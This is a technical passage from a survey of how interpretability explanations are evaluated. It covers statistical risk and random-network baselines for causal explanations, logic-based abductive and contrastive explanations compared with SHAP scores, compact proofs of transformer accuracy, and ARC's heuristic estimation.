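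To do that, a researcher has to specify a task with three parts. The first is a distribution $\mu$ over queries, where a query is any well-defined question about the network as a causal model, such as what it would output after a given swap. She also needs a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, each of which gives its own answer $S_e(q)$ to a query $q$, and a measure $D$ of the error between that answer and the network's true answer $q(f)$. The population risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error over all the queries:

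$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D(q(f), S_e(q))\bigr].$$

The residual risk is the lowest population risk that any explanation in the class achieves. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 minus the population risk when the queries are equally likely interchange interventions and a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

In the adding network, let the queries be swaps at $A$ between random inputs, and let the class contain the five hypotheses in the table. "$A$ holds $x + y$" has a risk of 0, so the residual risk is also 0. "$A$ holds $y + z$" has a risk of 0.933. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can go wrong, and each can occur even in this network.

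- Estimation error comes from testing too few queries. A hypothesis that fails on 5 percent of swaps will still pass 20 random tests 36 percent of the time.
- Misspecification means that no explanation in the class is good enough. If the researcher never thinks of $x + y$, the best of her other four hypotheses has a risk of 0.9. Reporting the residual risk would reveal this, whereas reporting only which hypothesis came first would hide it.
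- Non-identifiability means that several explanations fit the queries equally well. If every source raises all three digits by the same amount, as (4, 5, 6) does, then $x + y$, $x + z$ and $y + z$ all have a risk of 0. A million more pairs of that kind would not separate them.
- A mismatch arises when a researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another. Ablating $A$ measures whether the output depends on $A$. Someone who concludes from it that $A$ adds $x$ and $y$ has claimed more than she measured.

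More data reduces only the estimation error. Researchers typically report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) without an error bar, which is one of the easier problems to fix. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) develops statistical guarantees for interventional claims. When several explanations tie, Asiaee advises reporting all of them or adding new kinds of query that might break the tie.

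The paper acknowledges that a researcher using the framework can still choose a task that makes her preferred explanation come out best. The framework only requires her to report the choice, so that a reader can see, for example, that she considered just five hypotheses.

### Testing against random networks

The paper's remedy for dead salmons is a comparison with networks that have learned nothing. The researcher applies her method to the trained network and records a score, such as the accuracy of a probe or the IIA of the best alignment. She then gives the same architecture random weights, repeats the whole procedure, including any search for the best explanation, and records the score again. After doing this for $n$ random networks, of which $k$ score at least as well as the trained one, she computes the p-value

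$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 1}.$$

If training added nothing that the method can detect, the trained network is effectively one more random draw, and each of the $n + 1$ networks is equally likely to do best. With 20 random networks, the trained one beats them all by luck with probability 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Nineteen would give exactly 0.05. If one of the 20 matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, about 0.095. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. Without it, a researcher who tried 20 random networks and saw none do as well would get a p-value of zero, which 20 trials can't justify.

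Comparing a trained network with random ones can change the result of a probing experiment a great deal. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of the network. In a test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The other layers may well contain the same information, because much of it is already in the vectors that represent the input words and survives a pass through random layers.

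Which parts to randomise depends on the question. For Pythia-160m, a small language model, the paper kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places fairly well from the word vectors alone. They did better with the trained layers than with the random ones, and the difference was significant by the end of the network, which suggests that the trained layers also contribute to the model's representation of geography.

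The paper's claim that no dead salmon can survive a test against fully random weights is slightly too strong, because up to one in twenty would still pass at a threshold of 0.05. Passing shows that the trained network fits the explanation better than random networks do, but it doesn't show that the explanation is correct, since a rival explanation might pass the same test.

### Is there a true algorithm to find?

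Besides its reply to Bordt and colleagues, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers four other positions. One is that better methods will remove the failures one by one. The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines for probes, are themselves statistical remedies, even if they are not described that way. Another is that explanations should be judged by their usefulness in practice. The paper replies that without error bars or a random comparison, a test of usefulness can also favor a spurious explanation.

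Another proposal is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. This helps, but it doesn't always leave a single explanation. If a network contains two identical pathways and either is enough to produce the output, an explanation that mentions only the first is exactly as simple as one that mentions only the second.

The deepest disagreement is with mechanistic realism, the view that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the researcher's job is to find it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses causal abstraction to define when a physical system implements a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's internal computation is itself the explanation of its behaviour. They consider an account faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations layer by layer, and matching the outputs is not enough.

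The paper answers that a realist can keep this view but needs evidence that singles out one algorithm, which she can't have if the task is non-identifiable. This seems right, but a realist could reply that a tie between explanations shows only that the experiments so far were too weak, and that there is still a fact about which one is true. This reply is more credible for networks than for brains, because she can always try another kind of intervention on a network, and adding queries can eliminate explanations that had fitted perfectly but can never create new ones that do. In the adding network, one better source was enough to separate the rival explanations, but in a large network with redundant pathways, nobody knows in advance which interventions would do so.

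## Explanations as logical guarantees

Experiments on a large network leave most of its possible inputs untested. Logic-based explainability aims to produce explanations that provably hold for every possible input. These explanations refer only to input features and outputs, so they are identical for two networks that compute the same function by different algorithms. Researchers can therefore produce them without choosing between rival accounts of the internal algorithm, but can't use them to learn about it.

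*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces the field to two teams that began independently, one including Adnan Darwiche and the other Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva. Both wanted an alternative to methods such as SHAP and LIME, whose explanations carry no guarantee. For example, Marques-Silva describes an explanation of a loan refusal that also fits an approved application. If a bank blames a refusal on age and income but approved someone else with the same age and income, those two facts can't be the whole reason.

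### "Why?" and "Why not?"

Let $\kappa$ be a classifier, $F$ the set of its features and $v$ the input whose prediction needs explaining. Write $x_S = v_S$ when the input $x$ has the same values as $v$ on every feature in the set $S$. The set $S$ is sufficient for the prediction if

$$\forall x:\; x_S = v_S \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any feature from it. It answers the question "Why this prediction?" A contrastive explanation (CXp) answers "Why not another one?" It is a set $Y$ of features for which

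$$\exists x:\; x_{F \setminus Y} = v_{F \setminus Y} \;\wedge\; \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v),$$

and again every feature in it is needed. In words, some change to the features in $Y$ alone alters the prediction. Darwiche and his co-authors call the two kinds "sufficient reasons" and "necessary reasons." Both quantifiers range over all combinations of feature values, including combinations that no real person could have.

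The small loan classifier approves anyone with a steady job and savings, and anyone with a guarantor. Here are all the explanations for two applicants:

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, no savings, no guarantor | refuse | {savings, guarantor} | {savings}, {guarantor} |
| Job, savings, guarantor | approve | {guarantor}, {job, savings} | {job, guarantor}, {savings, guarantor} |

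In each row, every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. This follows from a general rule that Ignatiev and colleagues call minimal hitting set duality. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Suppose a set $S$ shares no feature with some contrastive explanation $Y$. Then we can alter the prediction by changing $Y$ while keeping $S$ fixed, so $S$ is not sufficient. If $S$ shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, then no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside $S$, so no change to the features outside $S$ can alter the prediction, and $S$ is sufficient. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore work out the other kind without querying the model again.

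It also follows that the same features appear in both lists. Logic-based researchers call these features relevant to the prediction and the rest irrelevant. The refused applicant's job is irrelevant, because the classifier refuses an applicant with no savings or guarantor whether or not she works.

Marques-Silva argues that even models simple enough to read need explanations of this kind. A decision tree for these loans might check the applicant's job first, then savings, then whether there is a guarantor. The refused applicant's path through the tree would include all three checks, although one of them made no difference to the decision.

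### Finding an explanation with a solver

To avoid checking inputs one at a time, researchers use a solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Marques-Silva points out that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, though large models can still defeat them. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, set out the usual deletion algorithm for boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees:

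1. Translate the model into logic. Each path through a tree becomes a conditional, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below $50,000, this tree outputs 1."
2. Add the condition that the prediction differs from the one to explain.
3. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
4. Release one feature and ask the solver whether any input now meets all the conditions.
5. If there is none, the features still fixed are sufficient, so leave this one free for good. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample, so fix the feature again.
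6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other feature. Those that remain fixed at the end are an abductive explanation.

For the refused applicant, we first release the job. The solver searches for an approved applicant with neither savings nor a guarantor and finds none, so the job stays free. Next we release savings. An applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor is approved, so we fix savings again. Releasing the guarantor also produces a counterexample, so we fix it again too, and the explanation is {savings, guarantor}.

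One pass is enough because a feature that the explanation needed when many others were fixed is still needed when fewer are. But the order in which features are released can affect the result. For the applicant who has all three, releasing the guarantor first leads to {job, savings}, and releasing the job first leads to {guarantor}. No feature in the algorithm's answer is superfluous, but another explanation may have fewer features.

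The guarantee also applies only to the predicted class. Chagas and colleagues point out that an explanation for a confident prediction may cover other inputs that the model puts in the same class with very little confidence. They compute the lowest confidence among all the inputs an explanation covers, and search for explanations that keep this minimum above a level the user chooses. In their experiments, these explanations were only modestly longer.

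### Advice with a guarantee

A contrastive explanation makes a weak promise, because the change it names may not work if something else about the applicant changes too. Ignatiev and colleagues propose a stronger kind, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which also lists what has to stay the same. It consists of a set $\gamma$ of features to change, an input $y$ that differs from $v$ only on $\gamma$ and supplies the new values, and a set $\delta$ of features to keep, such that

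$$\forall x:\; x_\gamma = y_\gamma \,\wedge\, x_\delta = v_\delta \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v).$$

The refused applicant has two ways to guarantee the loan. If she acquires savings and keeps her job, she will get it with or without a guarantor. If she finds a guarantor, she will get it regardless of her job and savings.

To compute one, the program finds a contrastive explanation and an input $y$ for which the change works. It then runs the deletion algorithm on $y$, without trying to release the features that changed. She has to keep any other features that remain fixed. The sets of features to change are the same as in contrastive explanations, so the new kind adds only the list of conditions.

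The list of features that an explanation holds fixed can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets. For boosted trees, the average explanation changed about two features and held eight others fixed. For small neural networks, it also changed about two but held 21 fixed, and the data sets had only 27 features on average. Advice that requires an applicant to keep 21 facts about her life unchanged is not very practical, although she does know when it applies.

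They also tried a definition from philosophy, under which a counterfactual is true if it holds in all the closest possible worlds. Applying it means listing every input that gets a different prediction with the fewest possible changes. One prediction had 17,697 such inputs, and 428 of the searches had not finished after five minutes.

### A tree whose deciding feature scores zero

Logical relevance and SHAP scores can disagree completely. Létoffé and colleagues show this with a decision tree that has three features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, giving 12 equally likely inputs. When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 4 for one input with feature 2 at 0, 7 for one input with feature 2 at 1, and 0 for the other four. Feature 3 is 0 or 1 in the inputs that give 4 and 7.

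The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), with output 1. Fixing feature 1 guarantees this output, and only a change to feature 1 can alter it. So {feature 1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant.

SHAP uses the expected output when some features are fixed. With none fixed, six inputs give 1 and the other six add up to 11, so the expected output is 17/12. Fixing feature 2 at 1 makes it (3 + 7)/6 = 5/3. Fixing feature 3 at 2 makes it (2 + 0)/4 = 1/2, and it is also 1/2 with both fixed. Once feature 1 is fixed, it is always 1. The score of feature 1 is the weighted sum of the changes it makes:

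| Already fixed | Expected output before | After fixing feature 1 | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 | −5/36 |
| feature 2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 | −4/36 |
| feature 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 | +3/36 |
| features 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 | +6/36 |

The contributions add up to exactly 0.

Features 2 and 3 can only move the expected output before feature 1 is fixed. Fixing feature 2 first raises it by 1/4, with weight 1/3, and fixing it after feature 3 changes nothing, so its score is 1/12, or about 0.083. Feature 3 lowers the expected output by 11/12 if it comes first and by 7/6 if it comes after feature 2, so its score is

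$$-\tfrac{11}{12}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} \;-\; \tfrac{7}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} \;=\; -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The three scores add up to −5/12, the gap between this output and the average, as they should. But ranking the features by the size of their scores puts feature 3 first and the only relevant feature last.

### Is the score wrong, or the way people read it?

The zero arises because fixing feature 1 lowers the expected output in some orders and raises it in others, and the values 4 and 7 make these effects cancel exactly. So feature 1 has no average effect on the expected output, but that average includes inputs where feature 1 is 0, and for those inputs features 2 and 3 do matter.

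The example also treats class labels as quantities. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 are only names for classes, we can rename 4 and 7 as 2 and 3, but doing so raises the score of feature 1 from 0 to about 0.28. If we instead ask whether the class is 1, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, feature 1 scores 0.5 and the others score 0, which agrees with the logical analysis.

That repair doesn't work for every model. The loan classifier has only two classes. If all eight combinations of features are equally likely, the refused applicant's SHAP scores are +0.08 for her job, −0.29 for savings and −0.42 for the guarantor. Her job is irrelevant, yet it has a positive score, because the classifier approves 75 percent of people with jobs and 50 percent of those without. I see no contradiction here, because a job helps applicants on average even though it made no difference to this one.

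Reversed rankings also occur in models that nobody designed as counterexamples. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two published two-class decision trees. They found that an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningitis, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For one meningitis patient, age and place of residence together guarantee the diagnosis, and so do age and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae (small red spots on the skin) is irrelevant, but its score of −0.143 is about three times the size of the scores for residence and vomiting.

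SHAP can be defended on the grounds that it measures something other than logical relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they can't think of any interpretation of the scores that would keep such examples from misleading people. They also quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, which claimed that any feature with "no influence" on the prediction would score 0. Their examples do contradict that claim if "influence" means logical relevance. But the formal property behind the claim is only that a feature scores 0 if fixing it never changes the expected output. SHAP has that property, and it doesn't require features 2 and 3 in the tree to score 0, because fixing them can change the expected output.

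Létoffé and colleagues call a SHAP score misleading when it fails to match logical relevance. Their examples prove that SHAP scores can be misleading in this sense, but not that logical relevance is the right standard. Whether the scores mislead anyone in practice depends on how people read them. Some people take a score of 0 to mean that a feature made no difference to the prediction, and the tree shows that this inference is invalid. But someone who only wants to know how each feature shifts the expected output gets a correct answer.

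Other defences of SHAP don't address the counterexamples. Létoffé and colleagues quote one from 2025 that cites SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its use in leading journals, and they answer that popularity can't establish rigor. A blog post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, argues that critics of such methods are perfectionists. Its author reports that SHAP and two other methods usually gave him or her a coherent picture of a model, but admits that this evidence is anecdotal. It may justify continuing to use SHAP for exploration, but it gives a patient no assurance about her own scores.

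### A score built on sufficiency

The Shapley formula divides whatever quantity someone chooses, so one can keep the formula and change the quantity. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) replaces the expected output with a test of logical sufficiency:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature's corrected score is then the share of orderings in which it completes a sufficient set. The idea comes from Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, who in 1954 measured a voter's power by how often her vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

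In the decision tree, feature 1 scores 1 and the others score 0. For the refused loan applicant, savings and the guarantor score 1/2 each, and her job scores 0. For the applicant with all three, the guarantor completes a sufficient set unless both other features come before it, so it scores 2/3, while the job and savings score 1/6 each. A feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and renaming the classes does not change the scores.

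Corrected scores are never negative, so unlike SHAP scores, they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also ignore the size of the feature's effect, which SHAP measures. In the credit score that adds up points for income and for years in the job, only both features together guarantee an applicant's exact credit score. Each feature therefore gets a corrected score of 1/2, and would still get 1/2 if the weight on income were ten times as large. An analyst can choose to ignore small changes in the output, but the corrected scores then depend on how large a change she ignores.

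Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, estimate corrected scores with a program called nuSHAP, which draws random orderings and records which feature completes a sufficient set in each. They compared it with SHAP on 50 predictions from each of ten tabular data sets and 20 from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their measure was rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for rankings with nothing in common towards 1 for identical ones. They applied it to the top five features, with the most weight on the first. These are the results for seven of the data sets:

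| Data set | Features | Mean overlap | SHAP (seconds) | nuSHAP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is almost no correlation between the two sets of scores, which is too strong for the smallest data sets. They are also surprised that the overlap never reaches 1. But if the calculation stops at the fifth place, as their settings suggest, two identical rankings score only $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$. This is the highest value they report, so some of the rankings probably matched perfectly.

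On the larger data sets, the two methods clearly pick out different features. This is evidence against SHAP only if one already accepts the corrected score as the standard.

### When a sample replaces the model

In these experiments, nuSHAP did not test sufficiency over every possible input, because repeating that test for thousands of orderings would take too long on a complex model. It used sample-based explanations, which replace "for every input" with "for every input in a recorded sample $D$":

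$$\forall x \in D:\; x_S = v_S \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

The program now only has to go through the recorded inputs that got a different prediction and check that each differs from $v$ on at least one feature in $S$. This check needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate."

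The guarantee is lost for inputs outside the sample. Suppose all the approved applicants on record had a guarantor and no steady job, some with savings and some without. Nobody on record with a steady job got a loan, so having a steady job is sufficient for refusal in this sample, and so is having no guarantor. The refused applicant's corrected scores become 1/2 for her job, 1/2 for the guarantor and 0 for savings. An irrelevant feature now has a high score and a relevant one has a score of 0, which is the fault the corrected score was meant to remove. The paper's assurance that nuSHAP never misleads therefore applies to the sample and not to the model.

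Contrastive explanations are more reliable when computed from a sample. If the sample contains an input that differs from $v$ only on certain features and gets a different prediction, then changing those features can alter the prediction, although a smaller change missing from the sample might also do so.

The size of the error depends on how much of the input space the sample covers. The data sets mux6 and corral have 64 possible inputs each, and the samples contained nearly all of them, so those two comparisons with SHAP are close to exact. For MNIST, the sample contained fewer than 3,000 of all possible 784-pixel images, so the overlap of zero may be due as much to the sample as to SHAP.

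### What counts as an explainer

Other researchers have tried to define explainers and explanations in general, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, represent an explainer as a process

$$\eta : X \times P \rightarrow Y \times E,$$

which takes an input from $X$ and parameters from $P$ and returns a prediction in $Y$ and an explanation in $E$. A second process, the optimizer, compares predictions with correct answers and updates the parameters, and a feedback loop repeats the two. An explanation is either a set of sentences in a formal language, such as "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane," or a mathematical interpretation of such sentences.

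This definition covers many systems because it requires little of them. It doesn't require the sentences to be true of the model, so a false rule about the loan classifier would count as an explanation, just as an abductive explanation does. The definition can help researchers classify methods, but not judge whether a particular explanation is correct.

Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors*, add a requirement of consistency. They consider functions of numbers between 0 and 1, which one can turn into logical rules by rounding every number to 0 or 1. Take $f(x, y) = \min(1, x + y)$. The inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) both round to (0, 0), but their outputs, 0.4 and 0.6, round to 0 and 1. The same rule would then explain opposite outputs, much like the explanation that fitted both a refused loan and an approved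 one. To exclude such cases, they call a function coherent if

$$\delta(f(x)) = \delta(f(\delta(x)))$$

for every input $x$, where $\delta$ is the rounding. In other words, rounding the input first never changes the rounded output. The minimum of two numbers is coherent, and the capped sum above is not.

Fioravanti and colleagues prove that a chain of coherent functions is coherent, and that combining the rules for its parts gives the rule for the whole chain. This would be useful for a neural network, which is a chain of layers. Without coherence, the combined rule can be wrong. For example, one function might turn every number below 0.5 into 0.2 and all others into 1, and the next might keep 0 as 0 and turn every positive number into 1. The chain always outputs 1. But after rounding, each function appears to return inputs of 0 and 1 unchanged, so the combined rule gives 0 for an input of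 0.

Modifying an incoherent function can make it coherent, but provably no method that leaves coherent functions unchanged always respects chaining. These theorems apply to whole classes of functions. Using them on a particular trained network would first require analyzing the network to show that its layers are coherent.

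## Proofs and calculations from a network's weights

Someone who knows that a program sorts lists can predict its output for a new list without running it. Some researchers think that understanding a neural network similarly means being able to derive its behaviour from its weights with less computation than running it on many inputs would take. Solver-based explanations also start from an exact description of the model, but each accounts for a single prediction. These researchers want to derive a fact about all the inputs together, such as the network's accuracy, and knowing the internal mechanism is useful because it shortens the derivation.

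### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks differed only in their random seeds. On average, they were right on 99.92 percent of all possible sequences.

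Each network has one attention head, a component that gives every number in the sequence a weight and uses those weights to average information about the numbers. The team worked out the mechanism on one network and confirmed it with measurements on all 151. The head favors larger numbers, and each step up in size multiplies the weight by about 3.4. It then raises the output scores of the numbers that received weight, and the number with the highest score is the answer. The order of the numbers has little effect on the result, and neither does a direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

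In the sequence (40, 39, 39, 39), the 40 gets about 53 percent of the weight and the three 39s share the other 47 percent. On average, a number raises its own score about 21.7 points more than it raises any other number's. So 40 outscores 39 by roughly (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7, or 1.5 points. In (40, 5, 12, 20), the 40 gets nearly all the weight and outscores the others by about the full 21.7 points. Near ties are therefore the risky cases, because even the weak direct path could make the wrong number score highest.

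### From mechanism to proof

So far this is a plausible story backed by measurements. To turn it into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and they prove that for every network $M$ of this design,

$$C(M) \;\le\; \Pr_x\bigl[M(x) = \max(x)\bigr].$$

Running $C$ on a particular network then gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The general argument is short, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the amount of computation $C$ needs. A program that always returns 0 is valid but useless, while one that runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences returns the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

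The first shortcut relies on the head computing a weighted average. For the sequence (12, 31, 50, 20), the program checks simpler sequences that keep the maximum, 50, and the last number, 20, and fill the other places so that at most one further number appears, as in (12, 12, 50, 20) and (31, 31, 50, 20). Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all these simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. The number of cases now grows with $64^3$ instead of $64^4$, and the program can reuse much of the arithmetic. However, when the network fails on a simpler sequence, the program has to count every sequence that depends on it as an error, even if the network gets it right.

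The shortest proofs use the rest of the mechanism. Since attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, a very simple approximation can replace the full table of attention scores. The program can also group all numbers far below the maximum and assume the worst case for them.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
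| Use the whole mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step below | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The averaging step shows how knowledge of a network improves a bound. Suppose two parts of a network both add to the right answer's lead, and both depend on some number $y$ in the sequence. When $y$ is 1, the first part adds 10 and the second adds 0 or 1. When $y$ is 2, the first adds 0 and the second adds 10 or 11. The lead is always at least 10. But if we take the worst case of each part separately, we get 0 + 0 = 0, because this combines $y = 2$ in the first part with $y = 1$ in the second. If we know that the second part varies mainly with $y$, we can move its average for each $y$ (0.5 or 10.5) to the first part. The first part is then always 10.5, what remains of the second is at worst −0.5, and the bound is 10.

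### How far a bound can grade an explanation

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on the 151 networks, then repeated the work on another 604 networks with sequences of other lengths. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds but left less of the network unexplained. The measure of what is unexplained is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. That number falls from about $2^{30}$ for a proof that checks every sequence to about $2^{13}$ for the shortest proofs.

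The simple approximation also fitted some networks' attention scores better than others. A better fit tended to go with a tighter bound for a proof of the same length, although even in the clearest case the fit accounted for only 41 percent of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source, since more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

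A short proof of a high bound is strong evidence that the explanation captures what matters, but a low bound is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the proof may just be poorly constructed. Among the shortest proofs, the same explanation of the same networks gave bounds from 0.0003 percent to 70 percent, depending on how the team handled the approximation errors.

Those errors are the main obstacle. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and approximating that product directly causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices separately and assumed the worst about how their errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Multiplying the matrices first would avoid this, but it requires the computation that a short proof is meant to save.

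A hundred errors of +0.1 or −0.1 each could add up to 10, but if their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it establishes that the errors mostly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why they do.

### Other tasks, and proofs about circuits

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to networks trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) and on group operations, such as combining two shuffles of a deck into one. These tasks are natural next cases because their correct answers follow from known algebra, so a researcher can state exactly what the network should compute. The networks also have layers of ReLU units, which the largest-number networks lack and Gross and colleagues had left for future work.

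*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead seeks guarantees about circuits. Researchers usually support a circuit by patching the rest of the network on a sample of inputs and checking that the output stays close to the original. The paper uses neural network verifiers, which are programs that prove properties of a network over a continuous region, to check the circuit for every input in a region and every patched value in a range. It also proves several kinds of minimality, which rule out unnecessary parts. In its experiments, the guarantees were substantially stronger than those from sampling.

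Minimality is harder to prove for circuits than for sets of input features. Fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, but adding a component to a working circuit can stop it from working if the component that normally cancels the new one's effect is still missing. The paper's search algorithms therefore rely on a condition it calls circuit monotonicity. Unlike a compact proof, a guarantee of this kind need not take less computation than running the network many times. It proves that the circuit is faithful over the region but doesn't show that anyone understands how the circuit works.

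### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* traces the problem to the difficulty of proving that something lacks structure. For example, a tenth of the decimal digits of π should be zeros, because nothing suggests that any digit is special, but a proof of this seemed out of reach when ARC wrote in 2024.

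ARC's alternative is to assume a lack of structure by default and revise the estimate whenever someone points out structure. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, make this precise for two quantities $X$ and $Y$. Without an argument to the contrary, one estimates

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y].$$

They call a procedure that turns such arguments into numbers a heuristic estimator. Its output is a best guess, not a bound. For the hundred errors, it would estimate the typical total, about 1, unless someone found a reason for their signs to agree.

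Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied the idea to a network that finds the largest number. The argument roughly follows the proof that checks the simpler sequences, but approximates the error terms that the proof has to bound. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

### One ReLU unit, by formula and by sampling

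A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a unit that computes $b = \max(0,\; 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum is then also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, so the average output is

$$E[b] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.3989.$$

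If the sum has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $x$. Formulas of this kind go back to at least 1999.

The alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, in which we draw $N$ random inputs, run the unit on each and average the outputs. The standard deviation of one output is $\sqrt{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)} \approx 0.584$, so the typical error of the average is $0.584/\sqrt{N}$. This error is 0.058 with 100 samples and 0.0058 with 10,000. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many samples. An error of 0.0001 would take about 34 million, whereas the formula gives as many decimal places as we like almost at once.

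With a second layer, there is usually no such simple formula. Suppose we add a unit $a = \max(0, x_1)$ and the network outputs $\max(0, a - b)$. Both $a$ and $b$ have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. We can approximate $a - b$ as Gaussian and apply the formula again, but we need the variance of $a - b$ to do so.

If we assume $a$ and $b$ are independent, the variance of the difference is 0.682 and the estimated output is 0.329. But the weights show that both units take $x_1$ as input, so they tend to rise together. Their covariance is 0.180, which lowers the variance to 0.322 and the estimate to 0.227. The exact answer is 0.178. The remaining error comes from the Gaussian approximation, because $a - b$ is exactly 0 in the 35 percent of cases where both units are off.

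Sampling is more efficient than calculation here. With about 56 random inputs, its typical error is as small as that of the better estimate from calculation. Calculation does better in a wide network, where the Gaussian approximation is much closer because each unit adds up contributions from hundreds of others.

### Matching sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns the comparison with sampling into a general standard. It conjectures that for any network architecture, some method of calculation can match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation, if given a suitable short explanation of the network's structure. In an early version, the "explanation" could simply state the answer, so ARC added the requirement that the same explanation support good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

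The calculation also has to be "mechanistic," a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a crude argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network with $n$ yes-or-no inputs, but 100 trial runs on different input combinations all return 1. Treating the runs as a sample would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimate can rise only to $100/2^n$, because the runs show the output for just 100 of the $2^n$ possible combinations and give no structural reason to think the others are similar.

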